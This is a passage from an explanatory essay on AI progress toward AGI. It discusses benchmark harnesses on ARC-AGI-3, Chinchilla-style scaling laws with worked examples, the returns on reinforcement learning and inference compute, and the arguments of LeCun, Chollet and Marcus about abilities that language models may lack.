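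They tested this with invented systems of algebra that the models could not have seen in pretraining. They trained models only on single operations, then gave them problems that required two to five operations in a row. The success rate on these longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. After reinforcement learning on easy steps, the models could solve some problems that they had previously failed in every recorded attempt.

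Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. With a 0.243 per cent chance of success per attempt, it would have a 27 per cent chance of solving the five-step task at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91 per cent chance in 1,000. Wang and colleagues call a task beyond a model if the model fails every time in a large but practical number of attempts, so by their definition the ability is new. Someone who accepts the same figures but allows thousands of attempts would say the base model already had it.

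The objection therefore refutes the claim that refinements are too small to matter, but it doesn't show that refinements can supply everything. Because the chances of success on the five steps are multiplied together, a model with no chance on one step has no chance on the whole task, however good it becomes at the other four. A system without long-term memory has this problem with a job that requires remembering last month's work.

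Gains can also come with losses. Reinforcement learning rewards the average result, and Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes got worse at particular skills while their averages rose. The problems that could no longer be solved in Chen and colleagues' experiment are another example. Adding up the gains from separate refinements may therefore overestimate their combined effect.

Developers also cannot repeat every gain. OpenAI can switch on retained reasoning only once, and a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 leaves almost no room for a better harness to improve it. Improvements in training methods, by contrast, have continued for a decade. A forecast that treats a one-off harness gain as part of a yearly trend will be too high, even though the gain was real.

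### Judging the system with its tools

Another reply, from Burnell and colleagues, is that testers should judge the whole system. OpenAI makes a version of this argument about ARC-AGI-3. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both retain reasoning and use compaction. A test that removes these features measures a system that no customer would choose to use.

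ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

OpenAI has the better argument on whether a system has reached AGI, because AGI is a claim about what a system can do, and nobody requires a person to work without notes. Memory features that work on every task count as part of the system. But if engineers study a particular benchmark and write software to suit it, they have done some of the thinking themselves, and the system may fail on the next unfamiliar task.

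Astra's results with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code, show that the model can sometimes write that software itself. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program for navigation, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats the outcome as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human players could not run code. But Astra built the tools while playing a game it had not seen before, so this is much better evidence of general ability than a program that engineers wrote for it in advance.

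Forecasting how fast AI will improve still requires treating the parts separately. Letting the model remember its own reasoning accounted for 37 points of the rise from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 99.9 per cent. An investor who saw only the two scores might expect the next model to bring another leap of the same size. One who also knew the source of those 37 points would expect less from the next harness and would want to know how long the models themselves can keep improving.

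## What scaling laws predict and where they stop

Scaling laws are the most precise tool available for judging how long large language models can keep improving. They forecast a model's error in predicting text, though people sometimes cite them as forecasts of AGI.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They then measured each model's loss, the average penalty for its predictions, on text it had not seen. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute. When they used the compute as efficiently as possible, the loss was

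$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $C_c$ is a constant that they fitted to the results. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, so it falls by 11 per cent. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. A laboratory could therefore train some small, cheap models and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending, but they noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

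"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a laboratory with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice and trained very large models on fairly little text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

This advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every training run for the same number of tokens, so their measurements from early in a run made shorter runs look worse than they were. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the discrepancy to these early measurements.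 To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues used about as much compute as Gopher had required to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on most tests.

Their formula for the loss is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where:

- $L$ is the average penalty per token at the end of pretraining.
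- $N$ is the number of parameters.
- $D$ is the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Even a perfect predictor can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose.
- $A/N^a$ is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- $B/D^b$ is the extra error that comes from limited training data.
- $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results, as $E$ is. The exponents $a$ and $b$ determine how quickly the error falls.

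Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

### A worked prediction

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,868, so the error from limited size is 406.4/4,868, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,517, so the error from limited data is 410.7/2,517, or 0.163. The table compares this model with one that has ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

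| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Error that always remains | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Error from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Error from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total predicted error | 1.937 | 1.814 |
| Part that scaling can reduce | 0.247 | 0.124 |

Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes 100 times the compute. This hundredfold increase halves the reducible error, and another would halve it again, to 0.062. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, as it has over the past decade, each halving will take a little over three years.

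The total error falls by only 6 per cent. The smaller model gives the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 14.4 per cent, and the larger one 16.3 per cent. A perfect predictor would reach 18.5 per cent.

These constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The new estimates were $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $a = 0.3478$ and $b = 0.3658$. Margins of error as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early.

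With the new constants, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the predicted error from 1.974 to 1.886 and cuts the reducible part by 56 per cent, from 0.157 to 0.069. The reducible part starts about a third smaller than it did with the old constants, because the estimate of the permanent part rose. The rule of thumb still holds, but the estimate of how much error more compute could remove depends heavily on the fit.

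### From prediction error to ability

The formula has no term for ability, and Gopher and Chinchilla show how loosely loss and ability can be connected. With the 2022 constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.993 for Gopher, less than 0.06 above its prediction for Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. Chinchilla scored 70 per cent in anatomy, compared with Gopher's 56, but only 32 per cent in college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37. Some of these differences may be chance, since each subject has a limited number of questions, but nobody could have worked them out from the loss.

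The average penalty over all tokens can hide large changes in ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the crucial step in a difficult argument, and a model goes from giving the right step a 1 per cent chance to giving it a 90 per cent chance. The penalty on that token falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.00045, less than one two-hundredth of the improvement in the worked example. Yet the model may now be able to follow arguments that it couldn't follow before. The average can also fall with little gain in ability, for example if a model becomes better at predicting the wording of cookie notices.

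For the same reason, $E$ is not a ceiling on intelligence. To predict text as well as possible, a model would have to anticipate the results in scientific papers, which might take far more knowledge than any person has. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect a model near that limit to be below, at or above human level.

The formula doesn't cover some abilities. $N$ and $D$ describe a model at the end of pretraining, so we can't use them to predict whether it will remember a conversation a week later.

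### Outside the fitted range

The larger model in the worked example has over 40 times as many parameters as the largest models that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. Their formula might still hold at that size, but fitting it to smaller models doesn't guarantee that. The formula also leaves out a slight bend that they noticed, as models grew, in the curve for the best possible loss at each level of compute. Because of this bend, predictions based on very small models differed from those based on larger ones.

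*Skaling* (2026) tests how well scaling formulas extrapolate by fitting several of them to one set of models and using them to predict the performance of other models. In four of its comparisons, the Chinchilla formula's error was roughly three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The paper's proposed formula was usually more accurate, but its errors also grew with distance from the fitted range.

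Marcus makes a broader version of this point. In a talk reported by R&D World, he said that scaling laws are empirical observations, not properties of the universe, and compared them to Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper and denser computer chips, which he said had run out. He is right that nothing in the mathematics forces the trend to continue. But the comparison also helps his opponents, because it shows that a trend can last a long time without a guarantee. Genewein and colleagues find that computing power per dollar has improved by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. They regard scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but acknowledge that some simple ones have broken down.

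### Text, money and power

Scaling also needs training data, which may run short. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on about 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on about 292 trillion. Even for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, they used Wikipedia more than three times. Repetition matters because they expected their results to hold only when a model sees each text about once.

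If a laboratory had only 14 trillion tokens of useful text, the formula predicts that the error from limited data would stay at 0.086. Even an infinitely large model would then have a total error of 1.776, only slightly better than the 1.814 in the worked example. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so running out of text is already a practical concern.

Genewein and colleagues think models may get past the shortage of data fairly smoothly by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. This works best where a computer can check the results. It also changes what the data contains, so a scaling law fitted to ordinary text might no longer apply.

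Cost also limits scaling. If hardware spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would rise about 9,500-fold in ten years, turning a $1 billion budget into more than $9 trillion. Electricity use would rise too, though more slowly than compute because new chips are more efficient. Growth in spending therefore has to slow within a decade or so, unless AI becomes a very large part of the world economy.

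Running costs already shape how companies build their models. The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter that Chinchilla made famous gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at 1,875 tokens per parameter. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.949 for that model, almost the same as Chinchilla's, with about a fifth more training compute and about a ninth of the parameters. So a company that releases a smaller model than last year's has not necessarily given up on scaling.

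### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

After OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, the debate about scaling shifted to other uses of compute. Laboratories could use more compute for reinforcement learning, or let a model reason for longer each time someone used it. Both methods improved results, but the scaling laws for pretraining do not predict either improvement.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that extra reinforcement learning brings little improvement for the compute it uses. His main evidence is a pair of charts of o1's scores on AIME problems, which OpenAI published with the model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times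 as much. This estimate fits a later chart for o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from 26 to 88 per cent.

Ord then compares both with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100, and two earlier studies suggest that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. The table gives his conversions, and the pretraining figures in its first two rows follow from the ratio in the last.

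| More reinforcement learning | Same gain from inference | Same gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | About 3 times | About 2 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | About 20 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |

The return is poor partly because a model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining it gets a correction at every token, while in reinforcement learning it may reason for thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

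Scaling up reinforcement learning looked cheap at first because laboratories were spending so little on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, ten times more of it raises the total training bill by only 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, ten times more reinforcement learning multiplies the bill by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord calculated that gaining the equivalent of one more GPT generation through reinforcement learning would mean replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size and using five years' worth of the world's electricity to run them.

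In November 2025 Ord expected perhaps another jump or two from reinforcement learning before the cheap gains ended. Further progress would then depend on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. Because this lengthens a model's reasoning without making it more intelligent, Ord worries that laboratories may be losing their ability to turn compute into intelligence.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Because its tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance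 generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch AI also thinks Ord has too little data for his 10,000-fold figure. He read the slopes off a few points on charts from one company, and methods have probably improved since o1. In another study, a better training method had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though the study used far less compute than OpenAI did. A slope twice as steep would bring reinforcement learning level with inference in Ord's comparison. His conversion to GPT generations is weaker than the 10,000-fold figure because it multiplies several rough estimates together, and one of the two studies behind it is about board games.

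The two positions are partly compatible. Falling costs make an existing ability affordable, but a laboratory may still be unable to afford to create the next one. If each new ability is very expensive at first and cheap two years later, AGI could exist for some time before most employers would want to pay for it.

Ord raised a related worry in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Longer time horizons would be less impressive if companies were achieving them by spending more and more per hour of human work replaced. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the cost of AI relative to human wages had not risen across successive models, measured at each model's 50 per cent time horizon. Even when it capped spending at one thirty-second of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. This is good evidence that rising budgets did not produce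 the growth in time horizons, at least for the kinds of task in METR's tests.

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling studies. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports on experiments that used over 400,000 hours of chip time and fits S-shaped curves to the results. These curves rise quickly in the middle and then level off. The paper examines how the training method affects both the final level and the compute needed to reach it. Any score that can't exceed 100 per cent must level off eventually, so levelling off alone doesn't mean that progress is ending. But a laboratory can't extend the steep part of one curve indefinitely, so it needs someone to develop better methods or harder tasks.

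### The reported slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, then known as Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Many readers concluded that AI progress as a whole was levelling off.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that everyone was looking for the next thing. He later called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said research would now lead again, with much bigger computers. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* quotes him as saying that "scaling" was a powerful word because it "informs people what to do". A company that trusts a scaling law knows what to buy, but in an age of research it has to find out which ideas are worth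 scaling, and most ideas fail. Sutskever didn't mean that compute had stopped mattering or that AI had stopped improving.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. It was better than GPT-4, but in mathematics it was well behind OpenAI's models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. GPT-5 followed in August, and Marcus called it "just okay". The reports of a slowdown may have been right about scaling alone, but the best systems kept improving, and Epoch AI's index had been rising faster since 2024.

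Pretraining continued to matter too. R&D World reported in 2026 that OpenAI had completed a new pretraining run called Spud. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that better pretraining makes the later stages easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while it learns by trial and error. If so, gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning partly multiply each other, and Ord's separate exchange rates will understate what a laboratory can gain by improving both. Brockman has an interest in saying this, and he also said the model drew on about two years of research, so its success would not show what size alone can do.

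The 2026 results don't refute Ord, because he had allowed for another jump or two. A harder test of his argument will come once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, because scaling it further will then increase the total budget by nearly the same factor.

### What AI researchers thought about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) included a survey in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. In it, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to The Decoder, 475 people took part, 67 per cent of them working in academia and 53 per cent based in North America.

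News coverage read more into this result than the question's wording supports. Fortune (2025) presented it as support for LeCun's view that scaling up language models won't be enough for human-level AI. But the question covered all current AI approaches, not just language models, and didn't specify whether "scaling up" included more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Someone who doubted only that larger pretraining runs would suffice could have given the same answer as someone who thought all current methods would fail. Landymore went further in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, but a method that is unlikely to produce AGI by itself might still be a necessary part of whatever does.

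The survey is good evidence that, in early 2025, most of these researchers didn't think AGI could be reached just by building bigger versions of existing systems. It is weaker evidence of how they would judge the systems of late 2026, because the panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and reports of a slowdown were in the news. Academics are also less likely than AI lab staff to have seen unpublished results, though they have less money at stake.

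No newer survey seems to have asked the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large survey of AI researchers published in 2025, but the researchers answered it in 2023. The cited results are about when machines will outperform people, not which methods will make that possible.

### Scaling alone and the present recipe

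Scaling laws predict that, with enough good data, scaling up pretraining alone should reduce a model's error by a roughly predictable amount, and that each further halving of the reducible part should take about 100 times more compute. Nobody has established what error corresponds to AGI, or whether any does, so it doesn't follow from the formula alone that a model of a certain size will be AGI. Diminishing returns don't show that AGI is impossible either, because a small fall in the error can accompany a large gain in ability.

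No comparable law covers the present recipe. The reasons to expect it to keep producing better systems are its record since 2024 and the growth in its inputs. If spending stopped growing, the hardware and efficiency trends that Genewein and colleagues report (1.5-fold and threefold a year) would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year, compared with 11 when spending grows too. Because most of these gains are proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, progress would continue at about three-fifths of its present pace. It would probably be somewhat slower, because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce more efficient methods.

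A limit on spending would more likely delay AGI than rule it out. But the current approach would fail if AGI needs an ability that language models can't gain from more compute and better training, even if the scaling trends continue.

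## Testing claims that language models lack an ability AGI needs

Several prominent researchers believe that AGI needs an ability of this kind, though they disagree about which one. Some of their arguments date from 2022 or earlier, when models were much weaker. Four questions help to test each claim:

- What is the missing ability?
- What failures should its absence cause?
- Do models fail in that way, and do the newest ones still do so?
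- Could the present recipe supply the ability?

A failure alone doesn't show that something essential is missing. In 2024 people mocked ChatGPT because it couldn't count the letter R in "strawberry", as one reader reminded LeCun in the exchange that NDTV reported. It failed because models receive text in pieces that usually contain several letters, rather than letter by letter, and later models learned to count the letters anyway.

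### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's best-known argument, which he presented in talks in 2023, is that language models can't produce long answers reliably. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose each token has a small probability $e$ of taking the answer off course for good. If the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course is

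$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the chance is less than 0.01 per cent. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

The mathematics is right, but the formula assumes that nothing corrects mistakes. If a system corrects 99 per cent of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.00001 and the chance of success rises to about 90 per cent.

| Errors caught and corrected | Chance of getting through 10,000 steps |
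|---|---|
| None | 0.005% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues tested this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $d$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^d - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. The researchers asked a small language model for one move at a time, threw out answers that showed signs of confusion, and repeated each question until one answer led the others by a large enough margin. The system made all the moves without a mistake. The researchers had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the result shows that error correction works but not that the model could plan such a long task.

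Mathematics has an even better checker in Lean, which rejects any invalid step, so a model can make many mistakes on the way to a proof without leaving any in the final version. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) quotes the organisations behind Lean and its main library as having "full confidence" in the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Most work has no such checker, and LeCun's formula is more useful there. Ord found in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fits METR's results fairly well. If each model has its own constant risk, the growth in the 50 per cent time horizon from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours means that the risk per minute fell at least 270-fold in about three years. LeCun's argument therefore doesn't prove that long tasks are impossible, but it is still a good reason to worry about mistakes that a system can't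 undo, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file.

### A model of the world

LeCun also argues that text can't give a machine an adequate model of the world, meaning an internal picture of how things behave that it can use to make predictions. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, and that no text explains this because it is too obvious. He predicted that even "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn it. About a year later, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly.

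LeCun also makes a more general argument about quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second, so the child has received roughly $10^{14}$ bytes of visual data. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He infers that most of what children know about the world comes from observing it. However, children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and can still grow up with normal intelligence, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

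Experiments on what models learn from sequences support both sides. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model produced moves that were legal in the new position, so it had learned a usable model of the board from the move lists alone.

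Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found a less reliable world model. They trained a model on taxi routes in New York, and it gave almost perfect directions. But the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. A system can therefore be highly accurate in familiar conditions despite having a poor model of the world.

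Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against the broad claim that language models can't build world models. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions it had to take. The notes are a model of an unfamiliar world, although each game follows fixed rules and always responds to the same action in the same way.

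LeCun answered Musk with the example of self-driving cars, by which he meant level-5 autonomy, a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. His statement about level 5 is still correct, because the self-driving cars that already carry paying passengers, which one reply called superhuman, run only in areas their operators have chosen.

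The driving example is weaker evidence about language models than it looks, because most of the software that drives these cars isn't a language model. Most definitions of AGI also leave out physical work. LeCun would reply that robots fail because they lack a world model, which thinking also requires, but Astra's success at planning in unfamiliar games makes that argument harder to defend.

Developers already train language models on images and video, which can supply at least some of what text leaves out. LeCun prefers systems that predict abstract features of what will happen in a video instead of individual pixels. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which his group released in 2025, was trained this way on more than a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of robot data, it could guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is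 good evidence for his method, but it doesn't show that language models trained on video would fail.

### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks most benchmarks measure skill when they should measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that the two differ because developers can raise a system's skill at a task just by giving it enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. By this definition, if two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first has shown more intelligence. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, therefore uses the term AGI only for a system that could learn anything a person can learn, as efficiently as a person does.

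ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The player sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. Chollet's theory predicted that language models would do badly however large they became, and for five years they did. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. That year Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). One of his reasons was that language models had drawn attention away from other research.

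In December 2024 a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were new. ARC Prize made the second test, ARC-AGI-2, harder by combining several rules in one puzzle. The first results after its launch, discussed in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, suggested that the gains on the original test hadn't carried over. But less than a year after the launch, a model approached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2.

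| Test | Launch | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3, 0% (2020) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3, 3% (2025) | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | All models below 1% | Astra, 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) |

The people ARC Prize tested averaged about 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost of $0.52 per puzzle, down from thousands of dollars per puzzle for o3's best result.

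In a comment that Willison quotes, Chollet conceded that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", which means the system is doing more than repeating memorised skills. But he added that it is little evidence of how close the system is to human intelligence. In April 2026, when the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, he said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's result five months later, Chollet called progress twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

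Chollet still maintains that pretraining alone isn't enough. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder reports that he credits the progress since 2024 to test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its approach while working on a problem. The results are compatible with this, since o3 and Astra both used reinforcement learning and long reasoning. His theory was right about scaling pretraining alone, but people were wrong to use it to dismiss models that add these methods.

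ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard in response to Astra's result. The benchmark's games have fixed goals and rules, whereas real work often requires people to decide what the goal should be.

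How efficient Astra looks also depends on the measure. It needed about half as many actions as the human baseline, so it learned the games from less experience with them. But its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts. Chollet's 2019 definition also accounts for prior experience. Astra had far more of it than any person, although the people had spent years playing games and handling objects before the test.

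### Generalising beyond the training data

Since the late 1990s, Marcus has argued that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and badly on others. Researchers call a difference between training data and later problems a distribution shift. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he wrote that models are great on "familiar problems with no wrinkles" and suspect on anything else. If he is right, small changes to a familiar problem should sharply reduce accuracy.

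In the 2024 paper *GSM-Symbolic*, researchers at Apple added irrelevant statements to school mathematics problems. One problem mentioned that some of the kiwis being counted were smaller than average, and many models subtracted the small kiwis. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, though by only 17.5 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length.

New competition problems are another good test, because models can't have trained on them. In April 2025 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis discussed a test in which models did very badly on problems from a mathematics contest held only hours before. The prediction failed that July, when Google's and OpenAI's models reached gold-medal standard on the new problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

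The paper most often cited in support of Marcus is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which researchers at Apple published in June 2025. They gave models the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* (Dubach, 2025) summarises the main findings. Ordinary models beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, reasoning models won at medium difficulty, and both kinds collapsed on hard ones. Near the point of collapse, reasoning models reasoned for less time, although they had tokens left. Giving them the correct algorithm didn't help.

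In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, Marcus cited these results to argue that models that can't reliably carry out a simple, well-known procedure aren't close to AGI. Willison thought the paper got more attention than it deserved. He saw it as a more thorough example of the trick questions that expose language models' weaknesses, with puzzles so long that models ran out of tokens.

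The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed Alex Lawsen and "C. Opus" (Anthropic's Claude Opus) as its authors. Lawsen had apparently posted it as a joke, according to RCR Wireless' *Thinking about 'the illusion of thinking'* (2025), but some of its objections were serious. Electe's *L'illusione del ragionamento* lists three: models hit their output limits, the automatic scoring misclassified partly correct answers, and some puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked models to write a program that prints the moves, rather than list the moves themselves, they solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

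The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, since a model shouldn't lose marks for failing to solve them, but the objection about output limits is only partly correct. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, that is about 330,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. But eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and Marcus pointed out that Claude almost never solved the puzzle with eight.

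Accumulating errors can explain that failure. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will solve the puzzle with seven disks 28 per cent of the time, with eight disks 8 per cent of the time and with ten disks almost never. Its score would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. This also explains why the algorithm didn't help, since a model given the right procedure can still make mistakes while following it. It doesn't explain why models reasoned for less time on harder puzzles. The program that Lawsen asked for isn't conclusive either, because the internet contains many such programs and a model could have memorised one. Together, the experiments show that the models of early 2025 carried out long procedures unreliably, but not that they couldn't reason.

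In 2026 Marcus still defended the paper, calling it "unfairly maligned" and claiming new support for it in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Neurosymbolic AI, which he has long recommended, combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols like those in a computer program.

Marcus (2026) was more positive about Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of its environment. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and expected the system to do best in fields where a computer can check the results. But if a language model learned to build symbolic models during training, Marcus may have been right that intelligence needs them but wrong that this kind of system couldn't learn to build them.

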